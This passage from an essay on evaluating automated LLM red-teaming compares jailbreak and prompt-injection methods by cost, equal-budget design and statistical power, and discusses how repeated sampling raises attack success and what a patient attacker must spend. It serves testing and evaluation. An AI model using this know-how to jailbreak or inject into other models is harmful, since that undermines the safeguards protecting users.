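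Readers should also check what cost an overhead percentage is divided by. *Evolve as a Team* (2026), on groups of AI agents that learn to work together better, reports an "overhead ratio" of 49%. This is the $172 spent on improving the agents divided by the total cost of $348. Dividing by the other $176, as in the EvoTox study, gives an overhead of 98%.

### Costs that go missing

Ready-made prompts can make a method appear to take no effort. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a list of finished jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs, and that the totals for AutoDAN and PRS also omit the effort of producing the ready-made text they start from. The EvoTox study likewise records no generator time for its jailbreak templates, although people had to write them. Zero is the right figure for a tester who only wants to run an existing list today. But once developers patch those prompts, someone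 has to produce replacements.

Papers also leave out the cost of the judge. EvoTox's classifier was so fast that omitting it would hardly matter, but language models used as judges can cost more than everything else combined. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of its costs. In its method, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the program that generates attack prompts. Two searches cost $115.85 in API charges, of which $76.05 went to judges, $36.20 to target models and $3.27 to generators. Judging was expensive because three models each read every prompt and reply in full.

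By contrast, *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports a total of $2.80 for 42 attacks, which covers the generator and the targets but not the three-model jury that debates the replies. If judging took 54% to 72% of the full cost, as it did in the two searches by Gautam and colleagues, that cost would be between $6 and $10. It may be lower, because the jury used fairly small models.

The choice of judge can change the cost of judging a hundredfold. Suppose each judgment uses 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. At the November 2026 prices in *AgentDoG2* (2026), 1,000 judgments would cost $4.00 with GPT-6.1-Sol and less than four cents with Llama Guard 3. A cheaper judge may still cost more overall if people have to label many more replies to correct its mistakes.

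Even the detailed account by Gautam and colleagues has gaps. It leaves out the cost of the coding agent, which studied the results of 186 rounds of testing and used them to rewrite the program. They also estimated token counts from character counts, and used GPT-4o's prices for two models without public ones. Recording charges as they occur is safer. *Proteus* (2026), which tests add-on skills for AI agents, took its total of about $125 from logs of every call to the generator, the target and the models that audit the skills. The most expensive item was a preliminary experiment, which a report covering only the main results would have left out.

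Papers rarely record staff time, so the best example comes from a privacy study. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people in anonymised search records. The testers spent 98 hours on planning, 153 hours on one attack that produced 93 hits, and 32 hours on another that produced none. The successful attack took 1.6 hours per hit, or 2.0 if the failed attack is included and 3.0 if planning is included as well.

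Red-teaming methods also involve hours of work that are easy to overlook. The EvoTox overhead excludes the trial runs that Corbo and colleagues used to choose its settings, the experts' toxicity ratings, and a survey in which 81 other people each compared 60 pairs of prompts. At 30 seconds per answer, the ratings and survey would take about 48 hours of people's time. The generator would need less than four hours for 100 sessions on one target, at 2.7 seconds per test. A tester who reuses EvoTox doesn't have to repeat all of this work, but anyone claiming that a new method takes little work to develop should count it.

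### Spreading a one-off cost

Some methods pay most of their cost before they meet the model that a tester cares about. If the preparation costs F and each target then costs v, the cost per target over n targets is

F / n + v.

Gautam and colleagues spent about $116 on their two searches, which produced two fixed sets of 200 prompts. They estimate that testing a further model costs $1 to $3. If v, the cost of testing each target, is $2, the total cost per target is $118 for one target, about $14 for ten and about $3 for a hundred. A method that needed no preparation but cost $20 per target would be cheaper only for six or fewer targets.

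The one-off cost can be much larger. In Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), *AGENTICRED*, a language model designs whole red-teaming programs, and a single search costs $500 to $1,000. This covers three processors for 120 hours each, including one for the judge, and about $10 of API calls. The hosting was shared, so the estimate is an upper limit. Spread over ten targets, it is $50 to $100 each, before the cost of running the finished program. By contrast, *Evolve as a Team* spent $348 on preparation, about an eighth of the $2,790 it spent on a single round of evaluation.

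It is fair to spread the cost of a search only over targets on which its results are useful. Prompts from the cheaper of the two searches by Gautam and colleagues succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini but only 3% on GPT-5.2. A company that tests only well-protected models might therefore have to pay for a new search.

When a method starts afresh on every target, its total running time grows with each model tested. Gautam and colleagues compared their prompts with those from AutoDAN-Turbo-R, which took about five hours per target for 100 goals with two rounds of improvement. The original paper allowed up to 150 rounds, which could have taken about 375 hours per target, so they kept the limit at two. Their comparison therefore shows how AutoDAN-Turbo-R performs with a small fraction of the rounds the original paper allowed.

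Measuring tokens per success can also change how methods compare. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which studies an attack carried out over long conversations, divides the average tokens per conversation by the ASR. Its own method used about 53,200 tokens per conversation and, despite its higher success rate, used the most tokens per success of all the methods compared.

Cost per success depends heavily on the target. Gautam and colleagues paid $0.07 per success when searching against moderately protected models and $0.29 against better-protected ones, even though each round of the second search cost less than half as much. Compliant models write long replies, which cost more but often count as successes. A low average cost per success, like an average success rate, can hide goals that the attack never achieves.

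### A cost table for the report

A report should include the table below, completed for every method and baseline, with "none" or "not measured" instead of blank entries. It should also state the hardware, the number of calls that ran at once and the date of the prices. Readers can then work out the overhead for their own target.

| Cost | What to record | How often it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and tuning the method | Staff hours, GPU-hours and charges, including abandoned runs | Once |
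| Training a generator or searching for reusable prompts | GPU-hours or FLOPs, tokens, charges | Once, or once for each group of similar targets |
| Ready-made prompts | Their source, and the cost of producing them if known | Once |
| Setting up the method for a new target | Staff hours, GPU-hours, charges | Once per target |
| Generator | Calls, input and output tokens, seconds, charges | Every test |
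| Target model | Calls, input and output tokens, seconds, charges | Every test |
| Judge that guides the search | Calls, input and output tokens, seconds, charges | Every test |
| Judge that scores the final results | Calls, input and output tokens, seconds, charges | Every reply scored |
| Failed calls and retries | Number, tokens, charges | Whenever they occur |
| Human labels and expert review | Number of people, hours, pay | Every comparison |

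## Comparing methods at equal cost

The easiest way to make a comparison look fair is to give every method the same number of tests. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, at the Brazilian security symposium SBSeg 2026) does roughly this with three methods. GPTFuzzer alters a shared pool of jailbreak templates, PAPILLON writes separate templates for each goal, and AttnGCG is a variant of GCG. Each had a limit of 500 iterations per goal on 18 HarmBench goals. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the final judge was Llama Guard 3.

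| | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 15 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Queries to the target model | 9,000 | 6,600 | Not reported |
| Tokens bought through an API | 0.99 million | 3.79 million | None |
| API charges | $0.47 | $2.70 | None |
| Running time | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min | 6 h 26 min |

The methods had the same nominal budget, but an iteration involved different work in each. In each iteration, GPTFuzzer wrote one new template and tried it on all 18 goals. PAPILLON wrote a new template for each goal, so it used almost four times as many tokens. AttnGCG used its 500 iterations to adjust a string of characters and then got a single reply per goal. GPTFuzzer's result is therefore close to a best-of-500 ASR, while AttnGCG's is a one-shot ASR.

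GPTFuzzer would probably still beat PAPILLON on a fairer budget, since it also cost less and ran faster. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from its search, because GPTFuzzer started from 25 human-written templates and PAPILLON started from none. The test also had 18 goals, so each goal changes a method's score by 5.6 percentage points.

### Three fair designs

A fair comparison can fix the cost and compare success, fix the success and compare cost, or plot success against cost over the whole range. Suppose the library tries two programs on its twenty novels. Program A makes small random changes to the seed question, at one cent per attempt. Program B uses a large language model to analyze each reply and write the next question, at four cents per attempt. The results below are invented.

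| Spending limit per novel | A: attempts | A: endings obtained | B: attempts | B: endings obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | 4 | 20% | 1 | 5% |
| $0.08 | 8 | 30% | 2 | 15% |
| $0.20 | 20 | 45% | 5 | 35% |
| $0.40 | 40 | 50% | 10 | 55% |
| $0.80 | 80 | 50% | 20 | 70% |

With a limit of 20 cents, A wins by 45% to 35%. With a limit of 80 cents, B wins by 70% to 50%. The curves cross between 20 and 40 cents, so testing only one budget could have made either program look better. Comparing the programs at equal numbers of attempts would not have shown the crossing, because B is ahead when each gets five, ten or twenty attempts.

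Comparing the methods at the same success rate gives a similar result. A gets 45% of the endings with a limit of 20 cents, while B needs a higher limit to get the same share. If the library wants 60%, it has to use B, because A levels off at 50%.

The curve contains both of the other comparisons, and measuring it can take little more work than measuring a single point. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) runs each method once, records everything, and reports the result after 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries to the target model. At each limit, it uses the method's chosen prompt if the method has stopped, and otherwise the prompt the method has scored highest so far. This works for methods that behave the same way whatever their budget, but a method that plans around its remaining budget needs a separate run at each limit.

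Papers disagree about what to hold equal when comparing methods. *Fair ASR* (2026) uses an equal number of calls to the target model. It argues against a single FLOP total because figures are lacking for closed models and because the generator, target and judge have different practical limits. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) compares methods twice, once with equal calls to the generator and once with equal tokens, counting an output token as three input tokens. Its method stays ahead with most generators both times, which is more convincing than either comparison alone.

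*Jailbreak Foundry* plots ASR against tokens per query, with only one point per method. PAIR has a high ASR but uses far more tokens per query than several methods with competitive ASRs. Such a plot reveals high token use, but one point can't show what ASR a method would have reached with fewer tokens. Measuring tokens per query also makes a method that sends many short queries look more efficient than it is.

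In the EvoTox study, Corbo and colleagues gave every method fifty tests, although an EvoTox test took 22% to 35% longer than a baseline test. A baseline could have run 61 to 67 tests in the same time. We can estimate how much the extra tests would matter for the random draws from HarmfulQA. If EvoTox's best score beats the best of fifty independent baseline replies with probability 0.9, then it beats the best of m times as many replies with probability at least 0.9ᵐ, ignoring ties. For m = 1.35, this lower limit is 0.87, still far above the 0.71 that Corbo and colleagues count as large. The result is less secure at equal computation, because with the 260% overhead in FLOPs from the earlier invented example, m would be 3.6 and the lower limit would fall to 0.68, which is below 0.71.

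### Three summary measures

A curve is hard to put in an abstract, so papers summarise it. The simplest summary is success within K attempts, which is another name for best-of-K ASR. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies the order in which a tester should try 30 ready-made attacks, and reports this measure alongside the average number of attempts:

average attempts = (1/n) Σ aᵢ,

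where n is the number of goals and aᵢ is the number of attempts up to the first success on goal i, or the full K if no attempt succeeds. Writing S_k for the success rate within k attempts, the same average equals

1 + (1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂) + … + (1 − S_{K−1}),

so a reader can work it out from a published success curve. A method that never succeeds has an average of exactly K, which makes the number meaningless unless the paper also gives K.

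A method that needs fewer attempts can still use more tokens. With K = 5 and GPT-5.2 as the target model, trying attacks in order of their past success rates achieved 77% of goals with 2.60 attempts on average. Letting another language model choose the order for each goal achieved 79% with 2.50 attempts. The attacks used slightly fewer tokens, 3,357 per goal instead of 3,535, but choosing the order took another 11,885. Total token use therefore more than quadrupled for a gain of two percentage points. The price would rise by less, because about 90% of the input used for choosing the order came from a cache and would be cheaper.

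The third summary, matched-success cost, is the least mean spending with which a method reaches a chosen success rate. In symbols,

C_α = the smallest T(B) among the tested budgets B with ASR(B) ≥ α,

where T(B) is what the method actually spends per goal, on average, when its limit is B. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate*, calculated it for their own method, L2C, and six others. They used 159 HarmBench goals, three runs per goal, and six limits between 2 and 8 million tokens. They ran each limit separately, because some methods take the remaining budget into account. The table shows five of the seven methods, with Llama 3.1 70B as the target model.

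| Method | ASR with a limit of 8 million | Mean tokens with that limit | Least mean tokens for 75% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 2.45 million | Never reached |
| L2C | 84.5% | 3.35 million | 2.40 million |
| AutoRedTeamer | 79.0% | 3.85 million | 3.30 million |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 76.2% | 4.10 million | 4.10 million |
| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 5.20 million | 3.40 million |

PAIR has the lowest average cost, but it never reaches a 75% success rate. EvoSynth reaches that rate at a lower cost than AutoDAN-Turbo when it runs with a lower limit. With the highest limit, EvoSynth costs more than AutoDAN-Turbo because it spends a lot on goals that AutoDAN-Turbo never achieves.

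Researchers should choose the success threshold before the results are in, because a different threshold can change which methods qualify. PAIR would have qualified at 65%. A matched-success comparison can also leave out preparation, as this one does. L2C used 12.4 billion tokens before the test began, and AutoRedTeamer used 6.8 billion. Since L2C then uses 0.9 million fewer tokens per goal, it would need about 6,200 goals to make up the difference.

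### Stopping early and dropping failures

Papers can calculate "cost per success" in ways that give opposite answers. Suppose two programs get up to 50 attempts at each of ten goals and move to the next goal as soon as they succeed. The first achieves two goals, after five attempts each, and fails on the other eight. The second achieves eight goals, after 20 attempts each, and fails on the other two.

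| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success, failed goals dropped | 5 | 20 |
| Attempts per success, all attempts counted | 205 | 32.5 |
| Average attempts per goal, failures counted at 50 | 41 | 26 |

Dropping the failed goals makes the worse program look four times as efficient, because the average then leaves out the resources the program used on those goals. This favors methods that succeed only on easy goals. Xing and colleagues therefore include failed goals in every average.

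Early stopping is sensible in practice, but every method has to follow the same stopping rule. If the second program had continued to 50 attempts on every goal, it would have used 62.5 attempts per success instead of 32.5, with no change in how well it attacks.

A comparison can also be unfair when one judge stops the search and another scores the result. Martignago and colleagues let PAPILLON stop on a goal once its own judge accepted a reply. PAPILLON failed on 14 goals, which would have taken 7,000 queries if it had used its full allowance of 500 on each. It sent only 6,600 queries in total, so it must have stopped early on at least one failed goal. The most likely reason is that its own judge accepted a reply that Llama Guard 3 later rejected, though PAPILLON's generator also refused some requests. GPTFuzzer kept searching after its own judge accepted a reply, and a goal counted as a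 success if Llama Guard 3 confirmed any of the accepted replies. PAPILLON had only one reply per goal to submit, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage.

The safest approach is to let every method run to the full limit, record each reply, and apply the stopping rule afterwards. *Diagnose Before You Refine* does something close to this for its own method. It records runs that stop only at a judge's score of 0.9, then reconstructs the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

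If a run fails for a technical reason, such as a server going down, the researcher should repeat it and report how often this happened. If the generator refuses to write a prompt, that is a weakness of the method and should count against it. On one of the two benchmarks in *AutoPI*, the generator produced nothing usable in 24% of one search's attempts, mostly because it refused the goal. Scenarios that the search never broke therefore got 378 real tests on average, out of a nominal 529.

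### Improving the prompt or asking again

A method with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between improving its prompt and collecting more replies to the prompt it has. Most search methods use nearly all of it to improve the prompt. With GCG's default settings, generating the single reply at the end takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested whether a different split would do better. (Beyer also led the later study of GCG set-ups described above.) They treat an attack as a choice of how many improvement steps to take and how many replies to draw after each, within a total limit in FLOPs. Extra replies took far less compute than extra steps. One improvement step used as much compute as 35 replies of 256 tokens in PAIR, 92 in GCG, 322 in AutoDAN and 392 in GCG-REINFORCE.

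They ran five methods with their original settings on four open models and 100 HarmBench goals. They saved every intermediate prompt and drew many replies to each one, so they could calculate afterwards how different splits of computation between improving prompts and drawing replies would have performed. Matching the usual set-up's results took the least computation when they drew 100 to 200 replies, instead of one, after fewer improvement steps. The best number for getting more harmful replies than the usual set-up was close to 500, the most they tried. Drawing more replies cut the computation needed for the same result by up to a hundredfold, or raised the ASR by up to 37 points for the same computation.

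This is partly because many searches barely improve their prompts. When Beyer and colleagues compared prompts from successive steps, they found that only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved them. Even GCG mainly reduced refusals and did not make the compliant replies more harmful.

The search still helps. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling fifty replies to the unaltered request achieved 46% of the goals, and sampling fifty replies after 250 steps of GCG achieved 79%. But those 250 steps took as much compute as generating 23,000 replies, and a thousand replies to the unaltered request were enough to achieve 65%. These figures don't show which approach would achieve more goals with equal compute.

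The figure of 100 to 200 replies applies to methods that need a lot of computation to produce each new prompt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models an attack that makes random changes to a request, so a new prompt takes little computation beyond reading it. The best number of replies per prompt is then small: 1.3 if reading a new prompt takes a tenth as much computation as writing a reply, 4.3 if the two take the same amount, and 9.1 if reading takes four times as much. If a new prompt takes no extra computation, the attacker should get only one reply per prompt, because a second reply to a poor prompt has the same low chance of success as the first, while a new prompt may have a better one.

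Many older rankings of methods need reassessing because they rest on one reply to each final prompt. This favors methods that produce a few reliable prompts and undervalues methods that produce many prompts with a small chance of success. The number of replies can also change how models rank. After 250 steps of GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B on a single reply, with an ASR of 20% against 37%, but less safe with fifty replies, at 87% against 79%.

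An old result is still valid for an attacker who gets one reply, but it provides little evidence about one who can keep asking. Researchers who saved their final prompts can measure the effect of repeated attempts with little extra computation by drawing a hundred replies to each prompt, without repeating the search. They will need a strict judge. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unaltered requests many times, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while a language-model judge gave 50%.

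The evidence for the new split comes from four models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Using fewer FLOPs saves time only if the replies can be generated in parallel.

### The same number of tokens

In *AutoPI*, a November 2026 study of attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads, Damianakis and Psounis make one of the most careful equal-compute comparisons so far. They first ran their own method's full search on 946 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for such attacks. The search generated about 147 million tokens and took roughly 51 GPU-hours. They then calculated how many attempts per scenario the other methods could make with the same amount of compute, including any training they needed. One of these methods, PIMiner, uses a library of strategies it collected beforehand. Another, Climbing the Hill, trains its generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards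 successful attacks.

| Method | Attempts per scenario | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, rewriting one strong seed | 601 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, trying every known technique | 529 | 42.9% |

PIMiner's generator writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt, so its budget runs out after 32 attempts. On the first attempt, PIMiner succeeds in 31.9% of scenarios and AutoPI's seed in 10.4%. When both methods have the same token budget, rewriting that seed overtakes PIMiner using only three quarters of it. PIMiner therefore ranks higher by first-attempt success, but AutoPI ranks higher when token use is equal, a reversal like the one in the library example.

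Climbing the Hill wins either way, but its place in the table depends on how its training compute is counted. *AutoPI* estimates the training at 78 GPU-hours or more and spreads it over 99,000 attempts on two benchmarks. A team that had to train the generator for this test alone would have used up the 51 hours before its first attempt. If the training were not counted, the method could have made 100 attempts and reached 87.4%.

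The token count also excludes the models' input, which probably favours methods with long inputs. A budget based on the researchers' own method may also happen to suit that method. Damianakis and Psounis reduce this risk by publishing curves of success against number of attempts, with the equal-cost point marked on each. They also ran a separate "limit test" that gave every method as many attempts as their resources allowed.

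### Equal access, unequal bills

Companies often buy a finished red-teaming service instead of choosing a search method, and the service's settings then determine most of the cost. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four services on 46 scenarios in ten working agent applications, including an email assistant and a trading agent. Each service tried each scenario three times, giving 552 valid runs in total. A service could send up to ten messages in a conversation or plant a single piece of text for the agent to read. Programs checked the application's records to see whether the attack had worked, regardless of what the service reported.

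| Service | Successful runs out of 138 | Mean time per run | Mean tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 119.8 s | 12,070 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 67.8 s | 18,400 (estimated) |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 132.5 s | 18,790 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 122.9 s | 19,400 |

The study fixed the number of interactions, not the time or tokens used. Three services happened to tie on success, so their time and token use can be compared directly. Dreadnode was fastest and PyRIT used the fewest tokens. Dreadnode's speed advantage comes from one application, ZerePy, where it took 24 seconds per run and the others took nine to twelve minutes. Without ZerePy's four scenarios, the average times would be about 65 seconds for DeepTeam, 69 for PyRIT, 72 for Dreadnode and 92 for Promptfoo. A buyer whose application doesn't resemble ZerePy has little reason to expect Dreadnode to be faster.

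Zhou and colleagues also report that the four services together succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, against 15 for the best single service. This comparison is also unequal, because the combination had twelve runs per scenario and each service had three. PyRIT might have succeeded in some of the three additional scenarios if it had been run twelve times. In four of the 18 scenarios, only one run succeeded.

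A PyRIT run costs between half a cent and two cents at GPT-4.1-mini's prices, by the study's estimate. A tester could afford many more attempts than the study allowed, so the 28 scenarios that resisted all four services may not resist a longer test.

### Choosing a budget

A developer who tests every release has a fixed amount of money and time, perhaps a single night, for each one. Methods should therefore be compared by their success within that budget. In the library example, a developer with 20 cents per novel should choose program A, even though B eventually finds more. Running time will often matter more than tokens, since a slow test delays the release. The budget should also stay the same across releases, because otherwise a rise in the ASR may only mean that the test got longer.

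An assessor who wants to know what a patient attacker could do needs the high-budget end of the curve. Such an attacker can keep trying for weeks and needs to succeed only once, so the comparison should include heavy repeated sampling as well as the best searches. It should also report calls to the target model separately, because a provider can limit them and may notice an unusual number. Matched-success cost is useful too, since it can express safety as the amount an attacker must spend to break a model.

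*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates such a price for an attacker who wants one jailbreak that works on many requests. It is approximately

price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate.

The last factor is there because an attacker who wants to reuse a jailbreak has to check that it works reliably, which takes far more attempts than getting it to work once. The leaderboard gives separate prices for an attacker who screens candidate jailbreaks with a short test first and for one who runs the full test on every candidate. Each price assumes a particular list of candidates, so an attacker with a better list would pay less. Likewise, if a success curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, its last point is a lower bound on what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

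## Running enough tests to tell methods apart

If one program extracts eleven of the library's twenty endings and another extracts nine, the difference may be luck, and a second test could easily reverse it. Chance affects a red-teaming comparison in several places, and each requires its own kind of repetition.

| Source of variation | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Which goals are in the test | The comparison, on more goals from the same population |
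| The generator's randomness | The whole search, starting again from the seed prompt |
| The target model's randomness | The target's replies to the same final prompt |
| The judge's randomness, if the judge is a language model | The judging of the same replies |
| The order of the goals, for methods that learn as they go | The whole test in several orders, clearing what the method has learned each time |

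Rerunning the whole search captures the combined randomness of the generator, target and judge, which is usually enough for comparing methods. It doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

The order in which a learning method attacks its goals can affect its measured success. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tested two such methods on the same five orders of goals in six settings. The first chose attacks by their record so far, with some randomness, and its success within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points between orders. The second also consulted a language model, and its success varied by 0 to 2 points. Order may explain only part of the first method's variation, since its random choices could also contribute.

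Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, groups these sources into two:

total variance = variance between goals + variance between runs on the same goal.

More runs reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of goals. A company that always tests its chatbot on the same 100 goals, and cares only about those, can ignore the uncertainty from the choice of goals, but researchers who claim that their method is better in general can't. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized" accuracy, and advises evaluators to specify which one they mean because the two need different estimates of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how a statistical model can estimate how much uncertainty comes from each source and how difficult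 each question is.

### How many goals a test needs

If a method achieves a share p of n independently chosen goals, the standard error of its ASR (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured success rate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. For 75 successes on 150 goals, the standard error is 0.041 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.58. The formula is inaccurate for rates near 0 or 1. For no successes on 50 goals, it gives an interval of zero width, but an exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as high as 7%.

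Two methods can have overlapping confidence intervals and still differ significantly. With 200 goals each, rates of 50% and 60% have intervals of 43–57% and 53–67%, but the p-value for the difference is about 0.04. Testing the difference directly is better than checking whether the intervals overlap.

Researchers can work out beforehand how many goals they need. To have an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

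n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

goals. Telling 0.50 from 0.60 takes 385 goals per method. Telling 0.40 from 0.65, the rates in the clinical trial example, takes only 59.

Published tests are often smaller than that. Beyer and colleagues cite safety papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 goals. The table shows the differences that tests of those sizes can detect, with HarmBench's full 510 goals for comparison. Its figures are for one result per goal and two methods whose true rates are equally far above and below 50%.

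| Goals per method | Margin of error on a 50% ASR | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | 30 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | 27 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | 19 points |
| 159 | ±8 points | 16 points |
| 510 | ±4 points | 9 points |

With 100 goals, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. When it does detect the difference, it overstates it, because the observed gap must be at least about 14 points to be significant. A literature full of small tests will contain many inflated differences, especially if researchers don't publish the tests that found no significant difference.

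Beyer and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the datasets, which commonly have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that key results in one leading laboratory's 2024 paper would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone. Researchers often cut the datasets down further to save computation and don't document which prompts they kept, so other teams have to rerun every baseline on their own subset. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, and that papers be required to use the full set for their main claims.

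### Using the same goals for every method

The calculation above treats the two methods' results as independent. If both methods attempt the same goals, some goals will be easy for both and some hard for both, and comparing the results goal by goal removes that shared variation.

Suppose methods A and B attempt the same 100 goals, and A achieves 50 and B achieves 60. If we treat these as separate samples, the p-value is about 0.15. Now suppose both methods achieve 45 of the goals and both fail on 35. Of the other 20, B alone achieves 15 and A alone achieves 5. If the methods were equally good, each of those 20 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. The same results are therefore significant at the 5% level when compared goal by goal. This comparison is a sign test, known in this setting as McNemar's test.

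The bracket in the sample-size formula becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of goals on which only one method succeeds. If d is 20%, detecting a 10-point difference takes 149 goals instead of 385. If one method's success on a goal is unrelated to the other's, d is 50% and the formula gives 385 again.

How much pairing helps therefore depends on how alike the methods are. Wang compared many pairs of language models on tests of ability and found that pairing typically halved the variance, which would reduce the 385 to about 193. Two versions of one attack may agree more than those models did, so pairing may help more. A suffix search and a fiction template may succeed on different goals, so pairing them may help little.

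Repeating each run also helps, especially when combined with pairing. In Wang's example of 164 programming questions, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Using both helps more because pairing removes only the variation in difficulty that the models share, and averaging removes only the randomness of individual answers.

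Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two in one formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here K is the number of runs per goal and δ is the difference to detect. The variance between runs on the same goal is σ_A² for one method and σ_B² for the other, and ω² is the variance between goals of the difference in the methods' chances of success. If each method's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across goals, with a correlation of 0.5 between methods, then σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6 and ω² = 1/12. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes 327 goals with one run each, or 92 goals with ten runs each, which is almost three times as many runs per method (920). Adding goals is therefore more efficient than adding runs per goal, but adding runs is useful once suitable goals run out.

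Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example sets the variance ω² to 1/9, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number needed to about 730. Most jailbreak datasets are still smaller than that.

Miller advises against setting the target model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness between runs, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make results vary more between goals. For example, a goal with a 60% chance of success might then always succeed, and one with a 40% chance might never succeed.

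### Fifty attempts at one goal

Attempts at the same novel tend to succeed or fail together, so treating each attempt as an independent result makes the margin of error too small. Suppose a program makes fifty attempts at each of twenty novels, and 250 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. With n = 1,000, the formula gives 25%, plus or minus 3 points. But in the extreme case, where every attempt reveals the ending for five of the novels and none does for the other fifteen, the test contains only twenty independent results, and the margin is 19 points.

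Most tests fall somewhere in between. With m attempts per goal and a correlation of ρ between attempts at the same goal, the variance is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 15.7, so the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the margin is 11 points. A best-of-50 ASR avoids this mistake if researchers count each goal as one success or failure, however many attempts it took.

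The remedy is to calculate each goal's success rate first, then the standard error across goals. Miller's "clustered" standard errors make the same correction when groups differ in size. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, they were three times as large as the naive ones. Red-teaming datasets can have similar groups, since near-duplicate requests are likely to succeed or fail together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models on several paraphrases of each question, resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Researchers can use the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), which handles paired, clustered and multiple comparisons with methods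 that are decades old.

### Testing EvoTox's scores

Corbo and colleagues compare toxicity scores rather than counts of successes, so they use the Mann–Whitney U test, which doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. The test pools the scores of two methods, ranks them from lowest to highest, and checks whether one method's ranks are higher than chance would explain.

The effect size Â comes from the same ranks. Suppose four sessions of method A have top scores of 0.36, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60, and four of method B have 0.20, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.41. Each session of A can be compared with each of B, making 16 pairs. A's lowest score beats two of B's, and its other three beat all four. A therefore wins 2 + 12 = 14 pairs, and Â = 14/16 = 0.875. With many sessions it is quicker to add up A's ranks, here 3 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 24, and use

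Â = (R/m − (m + 1)/2) / n,

where R is that sum and m and n are the numbers of sessions of A and B. This gives (24/4 − 2.5)/4 = 0.875 again.

Despite the large effect size, the p-value is 0.11. Eight scores can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and eight of those splits are at least this uneven in either direction. With three sessions per method, the p-value is 0.10 even if every score from one method is higher than every score from the other, so the fuzzing papers that used only three runs could not have reached significance with this test.

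With 100 sessions per method, chance alone rarely moves Â more than 0.08 from 0.5. EvoTox's values above 0.9 are far outside that range. But Â depends on how often one method outscores the other, not by how much. It would be 1 if every session of method A scored 0.42 and every session of method B scored 0.40, a difference in toxicity no reader would notice. The method with the higher Â can even have the lower mean. If A always scores 0.50, while B scores 0.40 in 60% of sessions and 0.95 in the rest, A wins 60% of the pairs but B's mean is 0.62. Corbo and colleagues plot the scores, so readers can judge the gaps, but a median difference with a confidence interval would have been more useful than more Â values close to 1.

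The 100 sessions also provide no information about other target models. Each session on Mistral only adds evidence about how EvoTox performs on Mistral. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is four, and the eleven pairings don't increase it because they reuse the same four models. If EvoTox and a baseline were equally likely to do better on each model, EvoTox would do better on all four about 6% of the time. Luck is less plausible than that figure implies because the margins were wide on models of very different sizes. But Corbo and colleagues didn't choose the models at random, and testing a fifth model would add more support for the general claim than running another 100 sessions on the first four.

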